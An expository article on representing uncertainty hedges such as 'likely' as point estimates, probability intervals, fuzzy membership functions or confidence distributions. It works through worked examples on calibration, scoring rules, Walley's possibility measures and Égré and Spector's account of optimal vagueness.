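# What AI hedges mean: point estimates, fuzzy membership functions and imprecise probabilities

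## Hedges, vagueness and four ways to represent them

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "possibly", that indicates how sure a speaker is. Large language models hedge constantly. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) observe in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that AI systems mostly express uncertainty in such words and seldom as explicit probabilities, although decades of research show that people attach quite different numbers to the same word. To check whether a model hedges well, researchers must first represent the word mathematically. They have tried a single number, a range of numbers, a graded function from fuzzy set theory, and a probability distribution. The same answers can look well judged under one representation and overconfident under another.

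Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact, and it replies that they likely do. The user could sensibly take "likely" to mean a probability of about 0.7 or 0.75, and English usage doesn't rule out 0.68. One could also hold that the chatbot has stated no probability and has only excluded some, such as 0.1. The word is hard to interpret partly because it reflects several kinds of spread.

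### Sources of spread

First, the event itself is uncertain. The drugs may or may not interact in this patient, and a forecaster who is sure that the chance is exactly 0.7 still does not know whether they will. A single probability is enough to express this uncertainty.

With imprecision, by contrast, the speaker's belief itself does not settle on one probability. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in some unknown mix. The chance of drawing black is 0.3, but the evidence only places the chance of drawing blue between 0 and 0.7. Some philosophers would let a person pick any number in that range, while others think a rational belief should cover the whole range. Following Isaac Levi, Lyon distinguishes these cases from those where a person has a precise belief but cannot quite report it, through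 haste or poor introspection. Below, "imprecision" refers only to unsettled beliefs.

Vagueness is a property of the word. A hedge is vague because no sharp boundary separates the probabilities it fits from those it does not. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) sets out the standard account, on which an expression is vague when it has borderline cases. For example, some people are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and no exact number of hairs divides them. Similarly, "likely" clearly fits a chance of 0.75 and clearly does not fit 0.2, while 0.55 is borderline. More information about the drugs would not settle whether "likely" fits 0.55. In a 1902 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of vagueness, Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than to the interpreter's ignorance.

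Vagueness and imprecision can each occur without the other. A doctor with data on a hundred thousand patients might know that the chance of an interaction is 0.55 and still hesitate over whether to call it "likely". A doctor with poor data might say "between 60 and 85 per cent", which is imprecise but has sharp endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) has a similar pair of examples, in which evidence that a coin's bias is about 2/3 is vague but specific, and evidence that the bias is definitely between 2/3 and 1 is determinate but unspecific. A belief can also be both vague and imprecise. Lyon argues that if someone reports that the urn holds *about* 30 black balls, the right belief about blue is no longer exactly the range from 0 to 0.7, or any other range with sharp endpoints.

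Listeners can interpret the same hedge differently. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) separate the range one person has in mind from the variation across a population. In the survey of 142 radiologists they use, 17.6 per cent took "possibly" to mean a probability of 10 to 25 per cent, and 16.9 per cent took it to mean 25 to 75 per cent. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked speakers of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on how confident an AI's hedged answer sounded. Some of the ranges did not overlap.

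A pooled chart of such answers doesn't show whether people disagree about what a word means or share one vague meaning. Ten people who each have a precise but different meaning for "likely" can produce the same smooth curve as ten people who share a single vague one. Research on language models has a related gap. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty about whether an answer is right from uncertainty about how to express that in words, and they know of no earlier work on models' stated confidence that discusses the difference.

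### "Likely" in four forms

The figures in this example are invented only to show the same word in each form with comparable numbers.

A *point estimate* represents the meaning of a hedge with one number, such as 0.7. Research on language models often uses point estimates. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 hedges from research in psychology and decision science, giving each a single value based on 336 human ratings on average. "Impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. Some of the underlying studies collected direct estimates and others collected numerical ranges. The table reduces both to one mean, which discards any information about spread in the ranges. A single number can also seem more precise than the speaker intended. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers round numbers, and "70 per cent" in conversation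 is often an approximation.

A *probability interval* gives a lower and an upper probability for an event, here 0.6 and 0.85 for an interaction. The probability of no interaction must then be between 0.15 and 0.4. The widest interval, from 0 to 1, is the *vacuous report*, which can never be wrong but conveys nothing. Intervals represent imprecise beliefs naturally, but they fit vague words less well. This one includes 0.60 and excludes 0.59, and no English speaker uses "likely" with such a sharp cutoff. Lyon raises the same objection to using intervals to represent beliefs, but still prefers them to single numbers because, though imperfect, they capture some of the imprecision.

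A *membership function* gives each probability a degree, from 0 to 1, to which the hedge fits it. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 and in which a thing can belong partly to a set. The function for "likely" is a trapezoid. It is 0 up to a probability of 0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.65, stays at 1 until 0.8, and falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.95. The degree at 0.55 is therefore (0.55 − 0.5)/0.15, or one third. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured such functions for individual people in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They took 0 to mean that a probability is not in the concept at all, 1 to mean that it is definitely in it, and values in between to mean that the word describes it to some degree.

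We can learn little about what a hedge means from the shape of its membership function alone. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) represents "probably" as a triangle that peaks at 0.37 and falls to 0 by 0.5, on its own scale of confidence. If we read that scale as the probability of an event, "probably" would apply only to events with less than a 50% chance of happening.

A *confidence distribution* is a probability distribution over the probabilities a hedge may stand for. For "likely" it is Beta(7,3), a distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the two parameters 7 and 3. Its density at a probability $p$ is $252p^6(1-p)^2$, its mean is 7/(7+3) = 0.7, and its standard deviation is about 0.14. Wang and colleagues model hedges this way and note that points and ranges are special cases. A point is a distribution with all its mass on one value, and a range is a flat distribution.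 Treating ranges this way is debatable, because a flat distribution makes equal stretches of the range equally probable, and a speaker with an imprecise belief has not claimed that.

| Probability of an interaction | Point estimate 0.7 | Interval 0.6 to 0.85 | Membership degree | Density of Beta(7,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | no match | outside | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | no match | outside | 0.33 | 1.41 |
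| 0.70 | match | inside | 1 | 2.67 |
| 0.90 | no match | outside | 0.33 | 1.34 |

### Why a membership function is not a probability density

The trapezoid and the Beta curve look alike in a drawing but obey different rules. The area under a density over an interval is the probability that the value lies in that interval, so the total area must be 1. Beta(7,3), for example, has about 63 per cent of its area between 0.6 and 0.85. A density's height may exceed 1, and this one peaks near 2.8. A membership degree cannot exceed 1, but the area under a membership function can be any size up to 1, so the trapezoid's area of 0.30 is valid.

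Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, use membership degrees for a different purpose, to grade which states of the world a decision maker takes to be possible, but their distinction between membership degrees and probabilities also applies to hedges. One state's membership degree can rise while the others stay the same, whereas raising one state's probability means lowering others to keep the total at 1. Likewise, a person can decide that "likely" fits 0.6 perfectly well after all without thinking it fits 0.75 any worse. Dominitz and Manski also distinguish membership from imprecise probability, in which a person considers several distributions over one fixed list of states, and each distribution must still add up to 1.

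Lyon warns against reading membership degrees as second-order probabilities (probabilities about which probability is right), even though Lyon's own example of a membership function is a Beta(21,6) curve. That curve would first have to be scaled down, because its density peaks at about 5 and membership degrees can't exceed 1. The same shape can represent either a membership function or a second-order probability distribution, depending on how it is interpreted, but converting one into the other takes extra assumptions. *Fuzzy set representation of a prior distribution* (2008) gives a one-to-one conversion, which requires a finite area after the transformation and membership degrees strictly between 0 and 1. It doesn't apply to the trapezoid, which reaches both 0 and 1.

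The trapezoid does support a *possibility measure*, an upper probability computed by taking the maximum of a membership function over a set of values. The trapezoid's highest value at or above 0.9 is one third, so the possibility that "likely" stands for 0.9 or more is one third. The possibility that it stands for less than 0.9 is 1. The two add up to more than 1, which upper probabilities may do, whereas Beta(7,3) gives probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95, which add up to 1. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, see a practical use for this freedom to exceed 1 when a list of candidate answers may be incomplete, because a model can give "none of the above" its own degree of possibility without lowering those of the other answers.

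### Credal sets and the unknown coin

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that the speaker treats as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one distribution.

Suppose a forecaster has two weather models and no reason to trust one more than the other. Model A gives rain 0.6, snow 0.1 and dry weather 0.3. Model B gives 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1. The forecaster can keep both instead of averaging them. If the forecaster also allows every weighted average of the two, the set is convex, and for a yes-or-no event such as rain it reduces to a probability interval, from 0.6 to 0.85. With three outcomes, the set holds more information than the intervals do. A forecast of rain 0.65, snow 0.05 and dry 0.3 falls within all three intervals, but neither model nor any weighted average of them produces it. The drug question has only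 two answers, so an interval fully describes the set.

Intervals and credal sets can also distinguish knowing that two outcomes are equally likely from not knowing how likely they are, which a single probability cannot do. Suppose a gambler has tossed one coin thousands of times and knows it is fair, but knows nothing about a second coin, not even whether it has two heads. If the gambler must give a single probability of heads, the natural answer is 0.5 for both coins, though for the second this is only because there is no reason to favor either side. With credal sets, the fair coin gets {0.5} and the unknown coin gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues describe the same contrast in language models as one between indifference and ignorance. When a model gives two answers equal probability, this may reflect good grounds for treating them as equally plausible, or a lack of knowledge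 about them.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that ignorance shows in how easily a belief moves. If each coin is tossed once and lands heads, the gambler's probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin it rises to 2/3, if the gambler started with belief spread evenly over all possible biases. The Encyclopedia's entry grants the distinction but objects that it does not explain why many people would rather bet on the fair coin. The reply also works less well for hedges, because a chatbot's user usually sees one answer and cannot watch the belief move. Still, the width of an interval does not measure only ignorance, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other also leave a wide range despite plenty of evidence.

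### Calibration and scores for single numbers

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. If a model gives a confidence of 0.45 to each of many answers, about 45 in every 100 of them should be right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster uses each confidence level. In practice researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

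$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m \, |r_m - g_m|,$$

where $w_m$ is the share of answers in bin $m$, $r_m$ the fraction of them that are right, and $g_m$ their average stated confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 drug questions, 60 with "likely" and 40 with "almost certainly". It gets 45 of the "likely" answers right, a frequency of 0.75, and 32 of the "almost certainly" answers, a frequency of 0.8. If an evaluator reads "likely" as 0.7 and "almost certainly" as 0.95, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Reading "likely" as 0.6 instead raises the ECE to 0.15, and reading it as 0.75 lowers it to 0.06.

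A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to doubt. This model was right 77 times out of 100, so attaching 0.77 to every answer would have given it an ECE of 0. For that reason researchers also use *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the drugs interact and 0.7² = 0.49 if they do not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 instead raises the expected score to 0.25. If the score were the absolute difference, the honest report would have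 an expected score of 0.42 and a report of 1 would have 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

Both the ECE and the Brier score need one number per answer, which an interval or a trapezoid does not supply. A rule that only checked whether a range was wide enough would favour ranges too wide to be informative. The evidence therefore needs to show whether each representation fits the way people and models use hedges, and whether anyone can check it against what happens and identify speakers who hedge badly.

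## Formal arguments about which representation fits a vague word

The trapezoidal membership function for "likely" assigns a degree of one third to a probability of 0.55. This could be a degree of fit, in which case "likely" describes 0.55 rather poorly. It could be the chance that a competent speaker who puts the probability at 0.55 would use the word. Or it could be a degree of possibility, which sets an upper limit on how strongly someone who hears "likely" may believe that the speaker's probability is 0.55. The curve is the same under all three interpretations, but a listener can calculate different things from it under each.

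### Degrees of fit

The degrees that Wallsten and colleagues collected from people are most naturally read as degrees of fit, which are enough for choosing words. If "likely" fits a probability of 0.7 to degree 1 and "possibly" fits it to degree 0.4, a speaker who believes 0.7 should say "likely". Degrees of fit help the listener less, because they are not beliefs and come with no rule for turning them into beliefs. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, makes this complaint about fuzzy methods in general. Walley argues that until someone explains what the numbers mean, nobody can assess them sensibly or justify the usual practice of combining them by taking minimums and maximums.

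Fit may also lack a natural scale. Squaring every degree in the trapezoid lowers the degree at 0.55 from 1/3 to 1/9 but keeps the order the same, so 0.6 still fits better than 0.55 and worse than 0.7. Someone who can only rank probabilities by fit has no reason to prefer the original curve to the squared one. Zadeh used squaring for another purpose, to turn "likely" into "very likely". That works on Zadeh's own curve, which is 0 up to one half and rises to 1 at certainty, because squaring it favours higher probabilities. On the trapezoid, squaring only lowers the degrees on the two sloping sides. The probabilities from 0.65 to 0.8 still fit best, so "very likely" would not describe higher probabilities than "likely".

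### From possibility to a probability interval

Walley proposes interpreting degrees of possibility as upper probabilities, and upper probabilities as betting rates. For example, the trapezoid gives a possibility of one third to the claim that the speaker's probability is 0.9 or more. A listener who accepts that figure should be willing to sell, for any price above a third of a dollar, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

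To get a probability for the drug interaction itself, cut the trapezoid horizontally. At height $h$ the cut runs from $0.5 + 0.15h$ to $0.95 - 0.15h$. At the bottom that is 0.5 to 0.95, and at the top it is 0.65 to 0.8. Walley's formulas average the lower ends and the upper ends over all heights:

$$\underline{P} = \int_0^1 \min\{p : \mu(p) \ge h\}\,dh, \qquad \overline{P} = \int_0^1 \max\{p : \mu(p) \ge h\}\,dh,$$

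where $\mu(p)$ is the degree at probability $p$. The lower ends average 0.575 and the upper ends 0.875, so a listener who hears "likely" should put the probability of an interaction between 0.575 and 0.875.

This averaging follows from the betting interpretation. Read as an upper probability, the trapezoid permits only some distributions over the speaker's probability. For example, a permitted distribution must put at least two thirds of its weight between 0.55 and 0.9, because everything outside that range has a possibility of at most one third. The permitted distribution with the lowest mean, 0.575, spreads its weight evenly from 0.5 to 0.65, and the one with the highest mean, 0.875, spreads it evenly from 0.8 to 0.95.

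Walley also gives a shortcut, which starts from any probability with degree 1, subtracts the area under the curve to its left to get the lower bound, and adds the area to its right to get the upper bound. From 0.7 the areas are 0.125 and 0.175, which gives the same interval. The interval's width equals the total area under the curve, here 0.30, so a vaguer word produces a less precise probability. The interval is a reasonable account of the listener's uncertainty, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the speaker. A doctor who knows that the chance is exactly 0.7 and says "likely" leaves the listener with a range 0.30 wide, entirely because of the word.

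The conversion also requires the sizes of the degrees to be meaningful, not just their order. Squaring the trapezoid keeps every probability in the same order, but the area becomes 0.25 and the result becomes 0.6 to 0.85. A researcher who measures degrees of fit and then applies Walley's formulas implicitly assumes that the degrees are also upper probabilities.

Possibility measures are too restrictive to assign directly to "interaction" and "no interaction", without a curve over probabilities. Walley points out that they give every event either a lower probability of 0 or an upper probability of 1. They can therefore represent "at least 0.5" but not "between 0.6 and 0.85", and the only precise probabilities they can represent are 0 and 1. A curve over the whole range of probabilities avoids this restriction, but it has many more numbers to justify.

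Walley's main example of a statement for which a possibility measure is the right sort of upper probability is "Mary is young". This statement is evidence that Mary is under 40, but not that she is over any particular age. Walley therefore sets a lower probability for each claim of the form "Mary is at most this old", rising from 0 at age 15 to 1 at age 40, and sets none for claims that she is over a given age. The resulting upper probabilities form a possibility measure. If a statement limits a quantity from both sides, the same construction generally gives another kind of upper probability. *A behavioral model for linguistic uncertainty* (Walley and de Cooman, 2001) develops the approach with monotonic predicates, which, like "young", fit less and less well as the quantity changes in one direction. De Cooman's earlier conference paper, *Describing linguistic information in a behavioural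 framework*, concluded that possibility measures can model simple statements of this form, but left open whether they are the only models that can.

"Likely" is monotonic if a probability of 0.99 counts as likely. The trapezoid should then lose its falling side, which makes the interval 0.575 to 1. But many speakers would find it odd to call a near-certain event likely, and Walley cites evidence that most people don't apply "probable" to very high probabilities. If "likely" excludes them too, it limits the probability from both sides, and the argument from "young" no longer applies. The trapezoid is still a legitimate upper probability, in the sense that bets based on it cannot guarantee a loss, but choosing it is a modelling decision that needs its own evidence.

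Walley's deeper worry is that any curve over probabilities seems to describe uncertainty about a true probability, and Walley doubts that there is one. The most natural candidate is the speaker's own exact probability, but someone who says "likely" may have chosen the word because they have no exact number to report. In that case, bets on the speaker's probability could not be settled.

Later work replaces the hidden number with something observable. *Lower Desirability Functions* (de Cooman, 1999) models uncertainty about whether another person would find a given gamble desirable. *A possibilistic hierarchical model for behaviour under uncertainty* (2002) uses bets on whether a decision maker would buy or sell a risky investment at a stated price. Such a bet can pay out because the decision maker's choice can be observed. For "likely", the question becomes whether the speaker would pay 60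 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the drugs interact. An observer can also record any prices at which the speaker hesitates.

### From chance of use to a distribution

If the degrees are chances of use, a listener can apply Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. They multiply the prior probability of each candidate value by the chance that a speaker with that value in mind would say "likely", then rescale the products to add up to 1. Suppose the speaker's probability must be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The trapezoid gives these values the degrees 0, 1 and 1/3.

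| Prior weights on 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Weights after hearing "likely" | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0.92, 0.08 | 0.715 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0, 0.27, 0.73 | 0.845 |

The word and its membership function are the same in every row, and only the setting differs. A pharmacist who mostly sees drug pairs with even odds of interacting should take "likely" to mean about 0.715, and one who works with notoriously bad combinations should take it to mean about 0.845. Anyone who infers what a hedge means from a language model's answers has to allow for the same effect. The mean can also fall outside the interval from 0.575 to 0.875. If the listener starts out almost sure that the speaker's probability is 0.9, the mean stays close to 0.9 after the listener hears "likely", because 0.9 is still a borderline case. The possibility reading and the chance-of-use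 reading can therefore give different results for the same trapezoid.

These results also count against storing a confidence distribution such as Beta(7,3) as the meaning of "likely". Under the chance-of-use reading, such a distribution is the product of the word's meaning, given by its membership function, and a prior. The distribution therefore applies only where that prior does, while the membership function carries over to other settings.

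Statisticians call a function of this kind a *likelihood*. It gives the chance of some data for each value of the unknown quantity, and its values need not add up to 1. Cattaneo, in *The likelihood interpretation as the foundation of fuzzy set theory*, argues that membership degrees are naturally likelihoods and warns that the connection between likelihood and probability can mislead. Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), in *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, also try to make fuzzy set theory and probability theory work together, against the view that natural language requires an alternative to probability. Only the ratios between a likelihood's values matter, so halving every degree in the trapezoid would leave all three rows of the table unchanged. But the halved degrees could no longer be read as possibilities, which require a maximum of 1.

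It is harder to say whether ordinary degrees are chances of use. "Likely" and "probably" both fit 0.7 perfectly, but a speaker can say only one of them at a time. Suppose speakers who believe 0.7 say "likely" half the time, and speakers who believe 0.9 say it one time in ten because "very likely" is available. With equal priors, the mean drops from 0.75 to 0.73. This change is small but would grow with stronger competition between words. A questionnaire about whether "likely" is *acceptable* at 0.9 will not detect the effect of this competition.

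*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) describes an imaginary language with "rhombus" and "rectangle" but no word for squares. Its speakers call a square a rhombus half the time and a rectangle the other half. A square is a clear case of both, so vagueness doesn't explain the split. A word's chance of use may therefore be below 1 because the word is vague or merely because another word also applies, and frequencies alone aren't enough to tell which.

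The trapezoid gives 0.55 and 0.6 the degrees 1/3 and 2/3. If speakers decided independently whether "likely" fits each probability, then one time in nine they would accept it for 0.55 and reject it for 0.6, which would be bizarre. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) avoids such results by treating a vague word as a distribution over precise meanings. For "likely", this can be done by picking a height at random and letting the word mean exactly the cut at that height. The chance that the cut includes 0.55 is still one third, but any cut that includes 0.55 also includes 0.6. A possibility theorist can use the same horizontal cuts by averaging their ends, while a probability theorist regards each cut as one thing the speaker might have meant.

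### When a distribution shrinks to its mean

If the listener does end up with a distribution over probabilities, the defender of point estimates has a strong reply: for one decision about one event, only the mean matters. Let an action be worth $a$ if the drugs interact and $b$ if they don't. Given probability $p$, its expected value is $pa + (1-p)b$. Averaging over a distribution of $p$ with mean $m$ gives

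$$ma + (1-m)b,$$

and no other feature of the distribution appears. A listener with Beta(7,3) should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the drugs interact. So should a listener who is certain that the chance is 0.7, and so should one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The expected Brier score is also linear in $p$, so all three should report 0.7.

Walley recounts that the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman modelled the word "probably" with a distribution over probabilities, then replaced the distribution with its mean, 0.9, arguing that such words don't warrant greater accuracy. Using the mean is mathematically sound for a chatbot user with one question and one decision, provided that the distribution was right.

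The argument for a single number fails when the listener keeps learning. Suppose "likely" describes how often two drugs interact across patients, and the next ten patients show no interaction. A listener who began with Beta(7,3) lowers their estimate from 0.7 to 7/20, or 0.35. One who began with Beta(70,30), which has the same mean but far less spread, lowers it only to 70/110, or about 0.64. A listener who was certain the rate was 0.7 doesn't change their estimate at all.

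Credal sets also have trouble with learning. Suppose the unknown coin's range from 0 to 1 is represented by the set of all Beta distributions. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, a listener who started from a uniform distribution would put the probability of heads on the next toss at 101/102. But the set also contains Beta(1,9999), which still gives 0.01, and other distributions that give even less, so the range barely narrows. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive learning. Lassiter argues on such grounds that a hierarchical model, with a distribution over probabilities, learns better than a plain credal set. Restricting the set solves the problem in this example. If the two Beta parameters must add up to 2, the range after 100 heads is 0.98 to 1. Lyon likewise holds that credal sets behave sensibly under realistic assumptions, though those assumptions then have to be defended.

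The mean is also inadequate when several events depend on the same unknown chance. If a listener is certain that the chance is 0.7 for each patient, and the patients are otherwise independent, the probability that ten patients all have the interaction is $0.7^{10}$, about 2.8 per cent. Under Beta(7,3) it is 8.7 per cent, because the chance could be higher for everyone, such as 0.9. A hospital that reads "likely" as exactly 0.7 would therefore badly underestimate the risk of a run of bad cases. The same problem arises for many users asking a chatbot the same question when they are considered as a group, although each user needs only the mean.

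The stronger objection, from ignorance, is that the listener should not have a single distribution at all. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a partial reply to Cheeseman, Dubois and Prade (2013) argue that probability measures cannot account for partial ignorance, imprecision and vagueness. They propose keeping the laws of probability where they apply. In Walley's example, someone who hears only "probably" and adopts a probability of 0.9 should be willing to stake nine dollars to win one. If such events happen 75 per cent of the time, that bet loses $1.50 on average. Walley would infer from "probably" only that the speaker accepts an even-money bet, which means a lower probability of 0.5.

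We can learn little about a person's state of belief from their betting rate, even a sincere one. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) work with a model in which a person can leave some belief uncommitted and divides it evenly among the outcomes only when forced to bet. Someone with 0.4 of their belief on an interaction and 0.6 uncommitted would bet at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same rate as someone with 0.7 on an interaction and 0.3 against. Dubois and colleagues prove that the least informative state of belief consistent with any given betting rates is a possibility measure. In this example it is the first person's state, which corresponds to an interval from 0.4 to 1 for the probability of an interaction.

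An interval, unlike a point estimate, can leave a decision unsettled. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if an event happens, and a listener gives the event a probability interval from 0.575 to 0.875. The listener would buy the ticket below 57.5 cents and sell it above 87.5 cents, but at 70 cents has no reason to do either. A bettor can decline the bet, but a doctor who has to prescribe something needs an extra rule for choosing within the interval. Depending on the rule, the doctor may act exactly as if there were one probability.

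### Sharp numbers for a vague matter

A membership function removes the sharp edges of an interval but introduces other sharp features. Under the trapezoid, "likely" stops fitting perfectly at exactly 0.8 and stops fitting at all at exactly 0.95. The trapezoid has four corners where the interval had two edges, and every point on its slopes has an exact degree of membership that no speaker would recognise. Lyon concedes that the fuzzy version of a credal set is also imperfect, because nobody has an exact real-valued function in mind, and Lyon cannot say why the second parameter of an example curve should be 6 rather than 6.1.

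Lyon's defence is that all these representations are models and should be judged by their usefulness. A point estimate summarises the location of a vague belief, and an interval summarises its spread. Lyon compares the point estimate to exact coordinates for the peak of a mountain whose boundaries are indeterminate. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open the practical question of how much a conclusion depends on the numbers somebody had to make up.

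If the trapezoid's rising side starts at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the converted interval begins at 0.55 rather than 0.575, so the averaging halves the error. The Bayesian calculation is more sensitive, partly because it uses only three candidates. The degree at 0.5 rises from 0 to 0.25, and with equal priors the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.71. Both changes are modest, but a sharp interval can do worse at its boundary. If its lower edge moves from 0.60 to 0.59, calling a probability of 0.595 "likely" changes from incorrect to correct.

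Actual disagreements over degrees can be much larger. Walley found that Zadeh, in two successive examples, gave a probability of 0.8 a degree of membership in "likely" of 0.9 and then 0.5, with no reason for either figure. The invented shape of a membership function can also make a result more precise than the judgements behind it justify. In another of Walley's examples, a football forecaster judges that a win is improbable, a win is more probable than a draw, and a draw is more probable than a loss. Taken as plain constraints, these judgements leave the probability of a loss anywhere from 0 to 1/3. Walley models each judgement with a possibility function whose degree grows in proportion to the margin by which the judgement holds, and combines the three by taking the minimum. The range shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.28. The forecaster has added no information, so the narrower range comes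 from the assumed shapes and the rule for combining them.

Walley instead translates most hedges into a single cautious number, a lower probability. This is 0.5 for "likely", 0.75 for "very probable", 0.85 for "highly probable" and 0.98 for "extremely probable". Each number should be low enough that nearly everyone who uses the phrase would accept a bet at that rate. Walley admits that 0.85 is somewhat arbitrary but prefers one arbitrary number to an arbitrary curve. These translations convey very little information because they set no upper limit. An event with a probability of 0.99 satisfies the translation of "likely" as well as one with 0.55, and an evaluator could never fault a speaker for hedging too much.

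A different objection to distributions is that they turn vagueness into uncertainty about a hidden number. If "likely" means "at least $t$" and the listener has a distribution over $t$, this seems to imply that there is a correct $t$ nobody knows, which is implausible for many words. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* credits earlier work by Lassiter with showing that a distribution over precise meanings avoids higher-order vagueness, the problem that the borderline region itself has no clear borders. Every candidate meaning is sharp, and only its probability is a matter of degree. But the probabilities still need an interpretation. They make good sense as a description of a population in which different speakers draw the line at different places. For a single speaker who has never drawn a line, they are at best a useful fiction, much like the exact degrees of a membership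 function.

### Why "around" can be more informative than "between"

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that a vague expression can be the better choice even for a cooperative speaker who has precise ones available. Their example is a party guest who didn't count the people there but is sure there were between 40 and 100. The guest thinks 70 the most probable number and puts 80 per cent of the probability between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out that 70 is the most probable number. "Between 60 and 80" has a one in five chance of being false. "Around 70" allows for 55 or 85 while still conveying that the middle values are more probable.

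In the model, "around $n$" means "within $y$ of $n$", where the language leaves $y$ open. A listener who doesn't know $y$ has some distribution over it and updates by

$$P(k \mid \text{around } n) \propto P(k) \times \Pr(y \ge |n-k|).$$

The last factor is the chance that the intended range reaches as far as $k$. Under the chance-of-use reading, this chance is a membership function for "around $n$", and its formula is the same as the one behind the three-row table for "likely". Values closer to $n$ lie within more of the possible ranges, so they gain probability relative to values further away. Égré and colleagues show that this holds whatever the listener's prior was. "Between" instead removes the values outside its limits and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rest.

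They then need a case where the vague message does better. The number can be anything from 0 to 8, and the speaker and listener initially treat all nine values as equally probable. The speaker then learns something that he cannot pass on directly, and ends up with the beliefs in the second column. The best "between" message is "between 1 and 7", since any narrower one would exclude a value the speaker thinks possible.

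| Value | Speaker's belief | Listener after "between 1 and 7" | Listener after "around 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 each | 0 each | 0.04 each |
| 1 or 7 | 0.01 each | 0.14 each | 0.08 each |
| 2 or 6 | 0.01 each | 0.14 each | 0.12 each |
| 3 or 5 | 0.16 each | 0.14 each | 0.16 each |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Égré and colleagues measure the remaining gap between the speaker's and listener's beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages how much more the true value would surprise the listener than the speaker, weighted by the speaker's probabilities, and is 0 when their beliefs match. The divergence is 0.89 after "between 1 and 7" and 0.65 after "around 4", so the vague message brings the listener closer to the speaker's beliefs. A listener who also considers why the speaker avoided "between" will infer an even sharper peak, which increases the advantage of "around".

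The result depends on the shape of the speaker's belief. If the speaker considered all the values from 1 to 7 equally probable, "between 1 and 7" would leave a gap of 0 and "around 4" a gap of 0.14. The result depends even more on which messages the speaker may choose from. In the original example, "between 3 and 5" covers 96 per cent of the speaker's belief, but the speaker can't use it because the divergence becomes infinite if the listener rules out anything the speaker considers possible. If the speaker could say "I'm 96 per cent sure it's between 3 and 5", and the listener spread 0.96 evenly over those three values and 0.04 over the other six, the gap would be only 0.24, much smaller than for "around 4".

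Égré and colleagues leave out explicit statements of confidence because they are cumbersome and force speakers to report on their own state of mind. Égré and Spector agree that a full account would include them, with a penalty for using them. The assumption that they are cumbersome is reasonable for guests at a party but weaker for a chatbot, which can easily add a percentage to a sentence, although the user still has to read and understand it. The proof shows that a vague expression can beat every plain range, but not that it beats an explicit statement of confidence.

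An older result by the economist Barton Lipman seems to contradict even this much, but Égré and Spector point out that the two results are compatible. Lipman showed that a vague language can never do better than a precise one in a cooperative exchange. He calls a language vague when a speaker who observes the same thing sometimes uses one word and sometimes another, for example by calling a person of 185 cm "tall" half the time and "short" the other half. Such random choice cannot help, because if one word serves better, the speaker should always use it, and if both serve equally well, the speaker loses nothing by always using the same one. For Égré and Spector, "around 4" is vague because its meaning leaves $y$ open, so it stays vague even when the speaker follows a fixed rule for when to say it.

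Lipman's argument applies to hedges under the chance-of-use reading. If a single speaker says "likely" for a third of the events with a probability of 0.55, a fixed rule for using the word would serve listeners at least as well, provided they know the rule. The fraction may describe how people talk, and it may be what a listener needs to interpret them, but it doesn't show how a speaker should choose words.

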